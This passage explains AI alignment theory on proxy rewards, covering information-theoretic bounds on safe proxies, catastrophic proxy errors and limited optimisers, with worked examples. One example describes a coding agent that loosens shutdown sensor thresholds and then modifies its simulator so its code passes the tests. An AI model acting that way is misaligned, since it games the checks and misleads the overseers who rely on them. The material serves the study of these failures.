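An agent that kept the world in its current state would have a return of 4.1. It would destroy nothing, yet its performance would be catastrophic to degree 0.47 (3.7/7.8) because it would prevent the improvements that people were about to make. Marklund and colleagues describe catastrophe as the undoing of benefits from human activity, but their measure also counts the loss of future benefits.

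The grid example does not show why falling to the orthogonal value would be a catastrophe, so Marklund and colleagues use an example from Minecraft, a computer game in which players build with blocks. A player has spent a long time on a city and is considering adding an AI assistant. The player would love one possible city and detest another, perhaps because they have a phobia of spiders and every building in it looks like one. The world has a billion cells and 440 kinds of block. A 12-symbol program in the programming language Python can give every arrangement of blocks the same probability, and almost every arrangement is a meaningless jumble. Another short program fills the world with air. Marklund and colleagues argue informally that no program of 12 symbols or fewer could describe a city worth having, so the orthogonal value represents the loss of everything the player built. Such a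 program would also hardly ever produce spider buildings, so the orthogonal value is still far above the worst case.

How simple a state is depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the player's ideal city is the simplest state. Marklund and colleagues dismiss such languages as pathological, but they have no general explanation for why simple states in ordinary languages are so rarely desirable.

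The orthogonal trajectory also does not have to obey the rules of the environment. In the uniform version, every block in the Minecraft world changes at random at every step, which no player could cause. On the grid, an agent that wandered off in an arbitrary direction would still collect some reward before it got far from the good square, so even an agent completely indifferent to human preferences would not quite reach degree 1. Marklund and colleagues first tried a reference point without this drawback, the return of a maximally competent agent that pursues a goal unrelated to human preferences. They abandoned it because it depends on what such an agent could achieve in a particular environment, which is hard to know.

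### The information in a safe proxy

A reference point of that abandoned kind appears in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), an earlier paper by the same three researchers. The paper works out how much information about the true reward a proxy must contain before a very capable agent can safely optimise that proxy. In one example, a coding agent has to reduce outages in a system with protective shutdowns. The agent lowers the outage count by loosening the sensor thresholds that trigger the shutdowns, then modifies the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. A designer who foresaw this could forbid it, but there are far too many possible failures to foresee and forbid them all.

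In the model, an outcome is a complete record of what happens, and its true reward is at most 1. The designer specifies a proxy once, before learning which outcomes the agent can bring about. The proxy is consequentialist, meaning it scores only outcomes. The agent knows exactly how each policy affects the outcome and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

The *contemporary value* is what the best policy that can be chosen without information about the actual environment or the true reward achieves. The *primordial value* is what the perfectly informed agent achieves when it optimises the best proxy that carries no information about the true reward. The paper assumes that the contemporary value is higher, and the designer sets a safety threshold between the two.

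**Theorem 1 (specification complexity).** Suppose that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and that they are also independent of which outcomes the agent can bring about. If optimising the proxy achieves an expected true reward of at least T, then

bits of information about the true reward in the proxy ≥ (1/a) × [T log₂(T/q) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − q))].

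Here q is the primordial value plus half a standard deviation, and T must be at least q. The half standard deviation allows for negative rewards and can be dropped if there are none. The attainability a is an agent's probability of bringing about a specific outcome when it tries to, maximised over all outcomes. The left side is the mutual information between the proxy and true rewards. If the designer builds the proxy from a message of fixed length, the message needs at least as many bits as this mutual information.

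### Why the bits multiply

The paper first proves the bound for a simple case. Suppose one outcome in 100 is safe, with a reward of 1, and the others are unsafe, with a reward of 0. Each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. But 90 percent of policies lead to safe outcomes, which could happen if most ordinary behaviour changes little.

1. Someone who picks a policy blindly gets a safe outcome 90 percent of the time, so the contemporary value is 0.9. A perfect optimiser with an uninformative proxy picks an attainable outcome without regard to safety, so the primordial value is 0.01.
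2. Imagine that each outcome carries one of a million labels at random, and that nature then draws one label. Only outcomes with that label are attainable. This gives each outcome the right probability.
3. For every label, some outcome scores highest under the proxy. The agent will bring about the highest-scoring outcome for whichever label nature draws.
4. The designer does not know which label that will be. To achieve an average reward of 0.5, the proxy therefore has to put a safe outcome at the top for about half of the million labels.
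5. Raising the probability of a safe choice from 0.01 to 0.5 takes at least 2.33 bits per label, the value of the expression in square brackets. (Certainty would take 6.6 bits, enough to pick one candidate out of 100.) Information about the outcomes with one label does not help with any other, because the rewards are independent, so the total is at least 2.33 million bits.

The designer is in effect writing a contingency plan for an agent that could end up in any of a million situations. The plan is necessary because the agent is skilled, since an agent acting blindly would have been safe nine times out of ten.

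### How much is 2.3 million bits?

The requirement is about 290 kilobytes, roughly the plain text of a short novel. That amount is not prohibitive, but it includes only bits that carry information about the true reward, and a comparison between two behaviours supplies at most one. The 52,326 comparisons in Tien and colleagues' robot experiments would supply far too few. The following table shows how the requirement changes for a threshold of 0.5.

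| Attainability | q = 0.01 | q = one in a million | q = 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 2,330 bits | 8,970 bits | 165,000 bits |
| One in a million | 2.33 million | 8.97 million | 165 million |
| One in a trillion | 2.33 trillion | 8.97 trillion | 165 trillion |

Attainability affects the bound far more than the rarity of safe outcomes does, because the bound is proportional to 1/a but depends only logarithmically on q.

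The paper's own estimate for a coding agent is much higher. Specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and the contingency plan might list millions or billions of outcomes, for a total of millions or billions of terabytes. But the first factor in the theorem is the information needed to pick out a safe outcome, which can be much less than the information needed to describe one fully. If one attainable outcome in 100 is safe, picking one out takes 6.6 bits, however long its full description is. For that factor to reach a terabyte, only about one attainable outcome in 2 to the power of eight trillion could be safe. Safe outcomes may be that rare, but the length of their full descriptions isn't evidence of it.

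Meeting the bound is also necessary but not sufficient for a proxy to be safe. The negative of the true reward contains all the information in the true reward, yet perfectly optimising it would produce the worst attainable outcome.

### Preferences that generalise

The result depends mainly on the assumption that rewards are independent across outcomes, which doesn't hold for people's preferences. Someone who hears that an outcome includes a city-wide blackout knows a good deal about its value without reading the rest of the record. If a 10,000-bit program could express everything the designer wants, a 10,000-bit proxy would be perfect, regardless of attainability.

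Theorem 2 relaxes the assumption by dividing outcomes into groups. All outcomes in a group have the same reward, and different groups have independent rewards. The bound keeps its form, except that a becomes the attainability of a group instead of a single outcome. How much this helps depends on which outcomes a group contains. Suppose a group contains a million outcomes, each attainable with a probability of one in a million. If their attainabilities are independent, at least one is attainable 63 percent of the time, and in a deterministic environment the requirement falls from 2.33 million bits to 3.7. If the outcomes are always either all attainable or all unattainable, the requirement stays at 2.33 million bits.

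The paper favours the second possibility because similar outcomes are likely to be about equally attainable. That is plausible for outcomes that are alike in every respect, but these outcomes are grouped by reward. Those in which the lights stay on and nobody gets hurt may otherwise have little in common, so an obstacle to one may leave many others attainable. The truth presumably lies between the two extremes, but they are so far apart that Theorem 2 does not settle whether a safe proxy is achievable in practice.

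### Questions and rules

The designer in the theorem has to cover every contingency because the proxy is fixed in advance. If the agent could ask questions after learning which outcomes it can bring about, it would only need to know about those. In the simple case above, an agent that asked about one attainable outcome at a time would find a safe one after 100 questions on average. The paper says its results do not cover agents that keep learning what people want, and it recommends research on such agents. Asking questions helps only if the designer can judge an outcome from a description, and an agent that has modified its own simulator might make that difficult.

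Another restriction is that the proxy scores only outcomes. The behavioural rule "pick any policy at random" contains no information about the true reward, yet it achieves 0.9 in the simple case. A proxy that scores only outcomes cannot express this rule, and a perfect optimiser with such a proxy would need millions of bits to do as well.

Current AI systems do not clearly fit the paper's model either. Developers usually stop training a system and then deploy it with its parameters fixed, so it is not explicitly maximising a reward when people use it. The paper leaves open when such a system is safe.

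### One wrong state

In a related result, Cross and colleagues measure a proxy's quality by its errors instead of its information. They consider a finite world in which each state has a value between 0 and 1 and the proxy is exactly right about all but a few states. They call a proxy catastrophic if every possible optimiser, given enough power, ends up in the worst states.

In one example, an AI controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. People give a value of 0.9 to letting both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 to turning only one, and 0 to turning both, which causes a crash. If a proxy is right about the first three settings but gives the crash a value of 1, every strong optimiser will choose the crash. In general, if people consider no state perfect, a proxy that is wrong about just one state can be catastrophic. With 20 switches there are over a million settings,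 and the designer would have to get the value of every one right to rule out a catastrophic proxy.

The requirement is looser if people consider some states perfect and assign at least three different values across all states. A catastrophic proxy must then both overvalue a worst state and undervalue every perfect one, since otherwise some optimisers would settle in a perfect state. With five perfect states, such a proxy must contain at least six errors.

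In a continuous world, no test of average accuracy can rule out a catastrophic proxy. Suppose the designer checks that the proxy is within 0.01 of the true value with a probability of 99.9999 percent, over states drawn from some probability density. Cross and colleagues prove that such a proxy can still pass, because it can stay close to the true value almost everywhere and have an extremely narrow spike at the worst state.

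An error limit that holds in *every* state would rule this out. If the proxy is never wrong by more than α, the state it ranks highest has a true value within 2α of the best, because the proxy can overrate that state and underrate the best one by at most α each. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, a blog post about the same research, accepts that such conditions filter out the worst proxies but argues that nobody could feasibly guarantee them, since a tiny local change to the proxy or the true reward can break them.

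Like the result on badly weighted features, these results show only that catastrophic proxies exist. The spike in the proof is an unnatural function that a learning algorithm might never arrive at. The blog post warns that if we estimate the probability of a catastrophic proxy by assuming that simpler proxies are more likely, the answer depends on the idealised computer used to define simplicity, which can be chosen to make the probability as large or small as one likes. The orthogonal value has the same weakness. Theorem 1 avoids the problem by putting the probabilities on the true reward instead of the proxy, but it assumes that rewards are independent.

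### A limited agent

If the proxy cannot contain enough information, the designer can weaken the optimiser. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* models this with an agent that starts by choosing at random among the best uninformed policies. The agent then weights each policy by exp(λ × expected proxy reward), where λ measures optimisation pressure. The ideal optimiser in the work on sycophancy uses the same form of weighting.

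**Theorem 3 ("Goldilocks' Law").** Suppose there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true reward. Then for any positive number of bits, there exist a proxy carrying at most that many bits and a λ > 0 for which the agent's expected true reward exceeds the contemporary value.

The proof uses a proxy equal to k times the true reward plus independent random noise. Reducing k makes the proxy's information about the true reward as small as required. As the optimisation pressure λ starts to rise from zero, the expected true reward changes at a rate of k times the average variance of true reward among the starting policies, so a small amount of pressure helps whenever some of those policies are better than others.

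The theorem does not guarantee that it helps much. Suppose an agent has 1,000 policies. Of these, 901 lead to the same safe outcome, which has a reward of 1, and the other 99 each lead to a different outcome with a reward of 0. The designer does not know which are which. If k is 0.1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the proxy carries less than a fifth of a bit of information about these 100 outcomes.

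| Optimisation pressure λ | Probability of the safe outcome |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90.10% |
| 0.056 (the best value) | 90.12% |
| 0.11 | 90.10% |
| Unlimited | 1.3% |

The largest possible gain is about 0.02 percentage points, and doubling the optimisation pressure from that peak loses all of it. A designer looking for the peak by experiment would need millions of runs to detect the improvement. According to the paper's abstract, the right limit on capability leads to "valuable outcomes", but the theorem proves only that the outcome exceeds the contemporary value by some amount.

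The theorem also gives no method for finding the right λ, which would again take independent information about the true reward. It doesn't cover every proxy with the required amount of information, either. A proxy equal to −k times the true reward, plus the same noise, can carry just as much information, but the expected true reward then falls as soon as λ rises above zero.

### Exhausted resources and missing information

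A more competent optimiser does more harm in both Theorem 1 and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem on omitted features, but the causes differ. The household that maximises food runs out of medicine because food and medicine have to be bought with the same money. The simple case with a million labels involves no such trade-off, and the agent misses the safe outcomes it could bring about only because the proxy doesn't identify which outcomes are safe.

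Neither theorem covers the other's example. The household example violates the independence assumption, because anyone who knows the formula for utility knows the value of every split. A designer could therefore repair the proxy with the few bits it takes to mention medicine. The simple case has no features or shared budget. Its loss is also limited, since the true reward can fall from 0.9 to 0.01, whereas the household's utility falls without limit as the lowest possible value of medicine does.

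The remedies also differ. A regulation guaranteeing everyone a minimum of medicine would limit the household's loss without giving the optimiser any information about what people value. It would not help an agent that faces a million unfamiliar situations and cannot tell safe outcomes from unsafe ones. That agent needs more information, permission to ask for it, or less power to search.

In both settings, weakly optimising the proxy can improve the true reward, which makes tests on weak agents misleading. A household that starts with too little food gains at first from a proxy that rewards only food, and the agent with 1,000 policies does slightly better under light optimisation pressure than under none. A designer who tested only weak optimisers would see an improvement, even though the same proxy would be disastrous under a stronger one.
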